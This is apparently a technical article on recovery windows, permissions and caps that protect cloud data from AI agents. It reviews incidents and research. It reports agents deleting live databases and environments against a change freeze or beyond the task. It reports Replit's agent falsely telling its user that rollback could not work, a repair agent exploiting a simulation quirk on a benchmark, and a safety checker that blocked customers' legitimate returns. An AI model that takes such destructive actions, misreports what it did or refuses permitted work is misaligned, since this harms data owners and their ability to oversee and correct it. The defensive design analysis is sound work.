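| Deleting the duplicates | Asked for it | Began deleting them through the AWS command line |
| Swapping the state file | Supplied the old file but didn't notice the swap | Replaced the current file |
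| Destroying everything in the state | Saw the proposal and didn't stop it | Proposed and ran the command |

Grigorev could have stopped the last step, but he thought it sounded logical because he still believed the state listed only the duplicates. So the agent, unlike the one at PocketOS, wasn't acting against instructions. He blames himself for thinking he could delegate Terraform's commands. A second approval request would probably not have helped unless it had listed the resources Terraform was about to destroy.

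### The copy that AWS could see

Around 11 p.m., Grigorev looked for the snapshot that AWS took every night at 2 a.m. The event log showed that AWS had created the snapshot, but he couldn't open it. AWS had deleted the automated backups along with the database, as it does by default.

At about midnight he opened a support ticket, then upgraded to a support plan with a one-hour response time, which added roughly 10% to his bill. AWS replied in about 40 minutes. Staff confirmed that the request was to delete everything, but they found a snapshot that wasn't visible in his account. After a call of up to an hour, they passed the case to an internal team.

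AWS restored the snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev rebuilt the database from it and counted 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers alone. The last nightly backup was 21 hours old at the time of the deletion, so some of Thursday's submissions may have been missing, though Grigorev doesn't mention any losses.

This is another example of lazy deletion, and it fits the AWS user guide's statement that recovery "might be possible" for up to six days. AWS doesn't guarantee recovery, though, and while he waited, Grigorev had to consider that the data might be permanently lost. He also had a contact at AWS and was willing to pay for faster support. A customer who believed the documentation that deleted backups are unrecoverable might never have asked AWS to restore them.

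AWS's deletion protection flag, which is off by default for databases created with Terraform, would probably have prevented the loss, and the rest of the platform was fairly quick to rebuild. Grigorev was following the agent's output and expected it to remove only duplicates, so an error about a protected database would have clearly warned him. But the agent chose *terraform destroy* after failing to delete something another way, and it might have switched the flag off to get past that error.

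Terraform's own *prevent_destroy* setting would have been at least as useful here, because it makes Terraform reject the whole plan. That would have saved the network and the servers too.

A customer-visible recovery window would have shortened the outage. The AWS Recycle Bin doesn't cover managed databases, so Grigorev couldn't have relied on it. Backups in a vault with a retention lock would have survived the command, and he could have started restoring them at 11 p.m. without waiting for anyone.

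Afterward, Grigorev turned on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS, though he acknowledges that someone can still switch either off from the command line. He also moved the state file to S3 and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup, checks it with a simple query and keeps it until the next day. Agents no longer run Terraform commands for him.

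### Replit's rollback

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a service that builds software from users' descriptions, deleted a live database that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using in a trial. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. When questioned, the agent wrote that it had broken explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

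Replit already had a rollback feature, which returned an app to an earlier checkpoint. When Lemkin asked about it, the agent replied that it had destroyed every version and that rollback didn't work for databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) recounts. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide had listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

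The data was therefore recoverable the whole time, and the danger was that its owner would give up. Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July and about the successful rollback on 19 July. A six-hour recovery window could have closed in between. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge an agent's account of what it had deleted, which seems wise, because an owner who notices a deletion in time may still not try to reverse it if they believe it is permanent.

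A deletion protection flag on the database might not have helped. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent deleted data from the live database, and flags like AWS's don't protect rows. A retention lock would have protected the checkpoints if the agent had really tried to destroy them, but it evidently hadn't.

Replit has since separated development databases from live ones. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to a development database, while the published app uses a live one. The owner can restore the live database to any second in the past seven days, although customers can shorten that window to six hours or turn the feature off, according to Replit's recovery guide. Rolling back a checkpoint no longer affects live data, so a customer in Lemkin's position today would need to use this restore feature instead. The separation is probably the more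 valuable change, since it keeps the agent's ordinary mistakes away from live data.

### A live database as scratch space

On 28 July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 emptied a developer's live Supabase database without running any command that looked like a deletion. The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report based on the developer's Reddit post, gives the most detail.

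The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. To compare two versions of that structure, Prisma needs a disposable "shadow" database, which it wipes and rebuilds from a folder of past changes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead. Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the folder was out of date and didn't include them.

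Within minutes, the agent went from reporting routine progress to stating that it had destroyed the database and was at fault. The developer therefore learned of the deletion quickly but had no way to undo it. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources, and the rest needed rebuilding. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page also records that the developer recovered or rebuilt most of it. The site was a personal project, and everything known about the case comes from its owner.

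Neither soft delete for databases nor a deletion protection flag would have helped, because the database itself was never deleted. From Supabase's side, a user with a valid password changed some tables. A retention lock would have protected the backups, but they had survived anyway and were incomplete. The developer needed either a continuous history like the one Replit now keeps or an agent that didn't have the password to the live database.

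Will Madden of Prisma confirms in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) that the company's tool wipes the shadow database without asking. Prisma's documentation warned customers not to use the same address for the shadow database and the main one. Madden argues that warnings don't work on agents, partly because the error messages name the option that bypasses the warnings. He cites another case in which an agent was warned about one change and went on to drop 87 tables.

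Madden was promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database, so he had a reason to play up the old version's dangers. But he admits that earlier versions suggested wiping the database when they couldn't resolve a problem, which reflects poorly on the company. Since version 6.15, Prisma has blocked the AI agents it detects from running its most destructive commands until a person consents. Either the developer had an older version or the comparison command, which sounds harmless, wasn't among the blocked commands.

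### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about whether an agent was to blame for a 13-hour outage at AWS in December 2025. According to GeekWire, four people told the newspaper that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon called this user error. It attributed the interruption to a role with the wrong permissions and argued that any developer tool, or a person, could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service for tracking AWS costs, in one region, and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon didn't say whether Kiro had deleted anything.

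The two accounts are compatible, because a role can have too many permissions and an agent can then use them badly. Amazon is right that the same role would have let a person delete the environment, but an engineer fixing a small fault would be less likely to consider deleting it.

No data loss was reported, so a recovery window would have helped only if restoring the old environment was faster than building a new one. A deletion-protection flag would have worked if Kiro's role couldn't remove it, which is doubtful because the role already had too many permissions. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to production systems.

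### Cyera's count of agent incidents

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a paper from the data security vendor Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They report 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system caused harm with no outside attacker. A separate breakdown lists 65 incidents involving deletion or the destruction of code.

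The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, or 218 in total, and the article doesn't explain how that relates to 188 or 344. At least one of the 65 deletions was from a personal computer, so fewer than 65 were from the cloud. Cyera sells protection against this kind of damage and has an interest in making it look widespread, although it also points out that companies probably keep many incidents quiet.

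Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise starting in December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. That is plausible, but this count also lacks a total to compare it with.

A more serious problem for judging recovery windows is that the sources often leave out what happened after the first news reports. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although both Railway and Crane had said a month earlier that the data was back. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs one of the trackers that Cyera drew on. An AI-generated summary in its *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery either. A count based on such records will tend to include successful recoveries as losses.

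## Designing recovery windows for AI agents

The argument for using recovery windows to protect cloud data from AI agents has five premises:

1. The agent's harmful act is a deletion.
2. Every path by which the agent can delete the data has a recovery window.
3. A person learns of the deletion and reverses it before the window closes.
4. The agent can't purge the data or shorten the window.
5. The customer can tolerate the interruption until the data is back.

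Recovery windows work only if all five conditions hold. If each condition held for 90% of an agent's mistakes, independently of the others, recovery windows would work for only about 59% of them. In the PocketOS deletion, apparently only one condition was unmet, because Railway's API had no recovery window, so the provider could have made the deletion recoverable by adding one.

### Harm without a deletion

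An agent can destroy data without deleting any resource. In July 2026, an agent emptied a Supabase database while running a command for comparing database structures. An agent can also overwrite a settings file or email the wrong customers, and storage providers can't recall emails.

One approach is to give agents only tools whose effects are reversible. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents built this way to repair faults in cloud systems without human help. Two of the agents detect and diagnose faults and have read-only access. A third makes changes, and a fourth undoes them if they make things worse.

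STRATUS rejects any action it can't undo, or replaces it with one it can undo. For example, if the repair agent tries to delete a file, its tools move the file to a backup volume instead. This is a soft delete implemented in the agent's tools rather than in the storage service. STRATUS also keeps a stack of system changes so the undo agent can reverse them, starting with the latest.

The repair agent works in batches of at most 20 commands. Before each batch, STRATUS records the system's state and calculates a severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the score is higher after the batch, STRATUS undoes the whole batch. In one example from the paper, an upgrade raises the score from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11, and STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, a faulty software image raises the score from 15 to 30, and STRATUS undoes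 the change, returning the score to 15. If the undo always works, no batch can leave the system worse than it was when the fault was first detected.

On a benchmark of 13 simulated cloud faults, STRATUS running GPT-4o fixed nine, and the best competing agent fixed six. STRATUS fixed only two with a single attempt, and three with retries but no undo. Failed repairs evidently left the system harder to fix, so undo helped the agent fix faults as well as limit the damage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found that researchers describe rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well they work.

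Thirteen faults is a small test. STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems on a second benchmark, but in eight of those problems it exploited a quirk of the simulation: restarting a failed component made the fault disappear. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that covers STRATUS, notes that the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from software repositories and testbeds.

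STRATUS's score would also miss a deletion that triggers no alert. If the repair agent removed a file used only for a quarterly report, STRATUS would keep the change. A person could still restore the file while it remained on the backup volume, but nothing would prompt STRATUS to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult in practice, especially for effects outside the system, and that their rules may not catch every destructive command.

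*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which agents can propose only seven kinds of repair action and a separate program checks each proposal before running it. That suits repair work, but a developer's coding agent needs far more than seven kinds of action, and the developer will probably give it a command line. For those agents, the practical protection against bad edits is a database that records its own history, like the one Replit now offers.

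### Protecting every path

Covering every deletion path is more important with agents, because an agent often tries another method when one fails. The recovery window is therefore safest in the storage service itself, as with files in Google Cloud Storage.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for changing the service rather than the agent. When a user changes their mind while an agent is working, the agent may have already done something irreversible that conflicts with the new instructions. In that case, no amount of planning can fully satisfy them. If the agent has done something that can only be compensated for, such as booking a ticket with a cancellation fee, it has to pay that cost.

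The proof's conclusion follows almost directly from its definitions, but the advice is sound. A more capable model can't restore purged data, so only changing the tools can reduce these losses. Zhai and colleagues list deleting unique data without a backup as an irreversible action, but a recovery window makes it reversible until the window closes.

### Undo deadlines

One request may trigger deletions in several services, whose recovery windows differ in length. Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to track these windows in *NaSh*, which describes a design for a command-line program that takes instructions in ordinary language. As an extension, they propose that API developers write an "undo" call for each ordinary call. Each reply would include an "undo context" with the information needed to start the undo and any limits on it, such as a deadline.

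A service that calls others would combine their undo contexts and return the combined context to its own caller. The simplest way to combine deadlines is to take the earliest.

Suppose an agent asks a company's account service to remove a former customer at 09:00 on Monday 7 December 2026. The account service calls three others:

| Deletion | Recovery window | Undo deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 30 days | Wednesday 6 January 2027, 09:00 |
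| Stored files | 7 days | Monday 14 December, 09:00 |
| Database volume | 48 hours | Wednesday 9 December, 09:00 |

The account service replies with a deadline of 09:00 on Wednesday 9 December. Anyone who wants the whole account back has two days, although the key will be recoverable for a month. If one of the services offered no undo, the deadline for the whole request would already have passed when the reply arrived.

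The reply should give dates rather than durations, because a shorter window can end later if it starts later. For example, if the account service doesn't delete the volume until 09:00 on Sunday 13 December, the volume's shorter window ends on 15 December, after the files' deadline on 14 December.

If the reply gives only a combined deadline, people may also give up too soon once it passes. On Thursday 10 December, the volume in the original example is gone, but the files and the key are still recoverable. The reply should therefore list each deletion's deadline as well as the combined one. It should also allow for the time a restore takes. If restoring the volume takes six hours and has to finish before the purge, the restore must start by 03:00 on Wednesday.

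Gyawali and colleagues present undo contexts as a future direction and haven't tested them. Many providers would have to adopt a common format before an agent could rely on undo contexts. The researchers also note that some services might reverse an action but not refund the payment for it.

### What agents know before they delete

If the recovery deadline appears in the reply to a delete request, the agent sees it only after the deletion. The agent, or the software that supervises it, needs this information beforehand to decide whether to go ahead. Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol can carry standard hints, such as whether a tool only reads data and whether its changes may be destructive, but there is no standard hint for the retention window.

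That may not change soon. In March 2026, the protocol's blog listed five open proposals for new hints or related features, and none of their titles mentions retention (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An apparent earlier draft of the post suggests a "reversibleHint" to distinguish moving something to the trash from deleting it permanently. This would help, but a yes-or-no hint wouldn't show whether the recovery window is 48 hours or 90 days.

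*Can You Undo It?*, by Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi of Two Much Labs, proposes a more detailed system called Reversibility Classes. A tool's record can include its undo window, and the class sets a default rule for the agent:

| Class | What it means | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The action changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and nobody outside has seen the change | Act, then notify |
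| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Nobody can reverse the action or make up for it | Never act without approval |

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers, putting 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. They then translated the standard hints into the same classes for the 481 tools where this was possible. The resulting class differed from their own for 118 of these tools, about a quarter. It was stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33. For 20 tools, an agent relying on the hints would proceed without the approval that the classification requires. For another 41, it would ask for approval that the classification doesn't require.

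The classification is a draft made with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample and gave 148 ratings, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, and only 75 matched the draft. The mismatch was worst for the tools in R1, whose effects an agent can supposedly undo by itself. Sufi left one of the 31 tools in that class and rated the other 30 as harder to reverse, so labels that mark an action as easy to undo deserve the most suspicion. Where the draft and Sufi's ratings differ, it isn't clear which is right.

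The classes also don't fit recovery windows well. An action belongs in R1 only if the agent's own identity can restore the data. If the company lets only a person restore it, which is often safer, the deletion moves to R3 and the agent has to ask every time. This puts a deletion with a 30-day window and an attentive owner in the same class as one that support staff might be able to reverse.

### Getting the news to a person

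People use agents so that they don't have to watch every step, which makes a mistaken deletion easier to miss. Gyawali and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to delete all log files in a folder called "/logs". It is unclear whether the request covers subfolders or hidden files. A user typing the command would have to decide, but one who delegates it may discover the agent's choice much later, after many other changes.

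Published work on agents covers recording what they do more thoroughly than repairing it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 papers, technical documents and other public sources about agents. The agent's tools were clearly described in 40 of them, monitoring records in 37, and recovery in only two. Some developers may have recovery features they haven't described, so these counts don't show how many agents lack them.

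The provider should notify a person as soon as the deletion request succeeds, rather than rely on the agent to do it. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told its user that the data could not be recovered. A useful notice would list everything the request deleted, including dependent resources, and give the identity that made the request, the undo deadline and a link to restore the data. NaSh's proposed "effect summaries", which list every file a command added, changed or deleted, would be a good model.

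The person also needs a way to restore the data without destroying newer work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small text files. Their program made an agent's edit, then a colleague's later edit, and then tried to undo the agent's:

| Method of undoing the agent's edit | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole earlier file | Lost the colleague's work in 4 of 4 tests | Lost the colleague's work in 4 of 4 tests |
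| Restore only if the file hasn't changed since | Left the file alone in 4 of 4 | Left the file alone in 4 of 4 |
| Merge the versions | Removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in 4 of 4 | Left the file alone in 4 of 4 |

In a database test, the agent created a table, someone else added a row, and the program undid the agent's action by deleting the table, which also deleted the new row. A simple check would have counted the recovery as a success because the database matched its original state exactly. In Git, undoing the latest commit removed a colleague's work and left the agent's in place, because the colleague had committed last.

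These tests used two or four samples each and made the changes one after another, so they don't show how often restores go wrong in practice. They do show that an undo can work as designed and still lose data. A cloud service can reduce this risk by restoring a deleted resource under a new name if anything has taken its place, and letting a person compare the two.

### Separate identities and a cap

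A company can stop an agent from ending a recovery window early by giving the agent its own identity and dividing the powers among three identities:

| Power | Agent | Recovery staff | Senior administrator, with a second person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request a deletion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Receive the notice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cancel a deletion or restore data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Switch off deletion protection | No | No | Yes |
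| Change the recovery window for future deletions | No | No | Yes |
| Purge data early | No | No | No |

Under this division of permissions, an agent can start a deletion by mistake but can't complete it. An intruder with a stolen administrator account can't purge data early, because no account has that permission. Recovery staff can't delete anything, so an intruder who takes over their account can undo deletions but can't start new ones.

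The case for denying the agent permission to restore data is less clear. An agent that notices its mistake could reverse it faster than a person, and in the July 2026 case the agent recognized the damage within minutes. But a hasty restore can overwrite newer work. A company might let the agent restore data only when nothing has replaced it.

Azure Key Vault (with purge protection on) and Google Cloud Storage already support much of this division. A separate identity is more reliable than the labels on agents' requests, which AWS adds automatically only on the servers it manages. The recovery staff's credentials have to be stored where the agent can't read them, since the PocketOS agent used a token it found in an unrelated file.

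Separate identities don't stop an agent from deleting too much at once. Suppose an agent works from a wrong list and deletes 300 databases in ten minutes, one every two seconds. It will probably finish before anyone has read the first notice. If one engineer needs 20 minutes to restore each database, restoring all 300 will take 100 hours. In a 48-hour window, the engineer could restore at most 144, working nonstop. The earlier condition for a rescue, N + A < W, fails because the number of deletions has increased A, the time needed to undo them.

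A cap on pending deletions would prevent this. If the provider refuses further deletions once five are waiting for review, the agent deletes five databases in about ten seconds and then gets an error. The engineer can restore all five in under two hours. A similar cap on Atlassian's script in 2022 would have saved 878 of the 883 sites.

The cap should count only deletions that the recovery staff haven't reviewed. If a deletion counted until the purge, a 30-day window would limit the agent to five deletions a month, and the company would soon raise the cap. Once a person confirms that a deletion is correct, the provider can let the agent make another, while still keeping the deleted data for the full window.

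The provider also has to count every resource a request would delete. Otherwise an agent could remove all 300 databases by deleting the project that contains them, which would count as one deletion. All the agents in an account should share one cap, because ten agents with a cap of five each could still delete 50 databases.

A low cap would be a nuisance in test systems, where agents may create and delete hundreds of temporary resources a day. The company could exempt a whole test account that holds no live data. Exempting resources with a "test" label would be riskier, because an agent that can edit labels could exempt a live database. The cap also does little against an agent that makes one wrong deletion a day, particularly if the reviewer confirms everything out of habit.

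### Interruptions, approvals and refusals

A recovery window turns permanent data loss into an outage, but for some systems even an outage is unacceptable. If an agent deletes a hospital's medication database, staff will need the records before an engineer can restore them. Such a database needs deletion protection that the agent can't switch off, so that a person has to approve any deletion beforehand.

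Requiring approval for everything would be tiresome. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often their rules would require approval by applying them to 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled simulated office, banking, travel and customer service tasks. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, the rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had succeeded would have finished without one.

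A much simpler rule, to ask before any action that writes data, would have produced 1,895 questions, so the classes didn't reduce the number of questions. The classes did better on runs where someone had planted malicious instructions for the agent. Their rules would have paused the harmful action in all 29 cases where the researchers could identify it, compared with 18 for the simple rule. All 11 extra cases came from treating a web page visit as a possible data leak.

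The replay used one model, now well out of date, and none of the tasks involved running cloud systems. It also kept counting past points where a real person might have refused and ended the run. The burden still seems large enough to favor recovery windows for ordinary deletions, since a window doesn't make the agent wait.

Software can also block risky actions. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested *POLAR*, a program that checks whether an agent's action can be undone before allowing it. Someone first writes down how to reverse each tool's effects. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it and scores each step from 0 to 1.

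An exact reversal normally scores close to 1. If the reversal has a cost, such as a cancellation fee, POLAR multiplies the author's confidence in it by one minus the loss. For example, a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 give a score of 0.855. An irreversible step scores 0. As with undo deadlines, the least recoverable step sets the score for the whole sequence. POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a complete sequence.

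Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with 150 attempts for each combination of model and company. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations. The best results were for weaker models on the airline tasks, where the score of one small model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 0.351 to 0.462. On the shop tasks, the score of a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked that model's attempts to process returns 150 times, and many of the customers were presumably entitled to return their goods.

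Even the improvements may not come from reasoning about reversibility. In one test, POLAR accepted only exact reversals. The airline's tools had none, so it refused almost every change. The score rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 gain in a separate run of the full version, which checks what can be undone.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the task score doesn't measure prevented harm, and POLAR never runs its undo sequences to see if they work. The results on the shop tasks are still a useful warning for cloud services. Users often want to delete old resources, and a program that refuses whatever it can't reverse will get in their way. If the service had a recovery window, POLAR could presumably allow the deletion, because it already has a category for actions that are reversible under a stated condition.

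### Volumes that stay in the list

A recovery window can confuse a caller because a deleted resource may still appear in listings. In August 2026, two Railway customers kept trying to delete volumes that were already being deleted.

meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, describes moving a database to another region and deleting the old service. Its volume stayed behind and didn't appear in the dashboard. The command-line tool reported that it had deleted the volume, and the API returned "true", but the volume was still in the list. meirelon tried five methods, including attaching the volume to a new service and deleting that service.

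alfer-svg (2026), in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, reports six steps, one of them through the AI agent in Railway's dashboard. alfer-svg then asked Railway to destroy the volume directly, and to leave alone a live production volume in the same project whose name was identical except for a suffix.

Railway's support bot told both customers that the deletion had worked. Each volume was in its 48-hour recovery window and would stay in the list until the purge. The replies also suggest that Railway extended the window to volumes deleted through the API, as it had promised after the PocketOS deletion. Railway had emailed meirelon a link to restore the volume. meirelon suggested a success message like "queued for deletion — retained for 48h", which would have ended the search at the first attempt.

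An AI agent might also see the volume still listed, conclude that the deletion failed, and try something more drastic, such as deleting the whole project. This is conjecture. The agent at DataTalks.Club did move on to *terraform destroy*, but it did so after another method had actually failed.

There is better evidence that agents repeat actions when they get no confirmation that the first attempt worked. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) let an action succeed and then withheld the confirmation. With a simple retry rule, the agents duplicated the action's effect in 53% of trials. But the retry rule was part of the test software, and the two models were small. Repeating an action is also different from choosing a more destructive one.

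Repeated requests are harmless if the service recognizes them. In three of the UndoBench tasks, the service could identify repeated requests by an attached key, and the agents caused no duplicates when they used it. A storage provider could similarly answer a second deletion request with the same status and deadline as the first, without restarting the window or purging the data.

A deleted resource that keeps its name could cause the same trouble. For example, an agent asked to recreate a password in AWS Secrets Manager might use the force-delete option on the old one to free its name, which would also remove the recovery window. An agent that can't purge may still try to delete something larger, which is another reason for the cap to count everything a request would delete.

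Providers could test how the reply to a deletion request affects what agents do next. A provider could set up 200 copies of a harmless project, each with an old volume and one that looks live, and ask an agent to remove the old one. In half the copies, the reply would be "deleted". In the other half, it would give the purge date and explain that the volume will stay in the list until then. If 12 agents in the first group went on to delete the project or the other volume, and only two in the second group did, the provider would have good reason to replace "deleted" with the longer reply.
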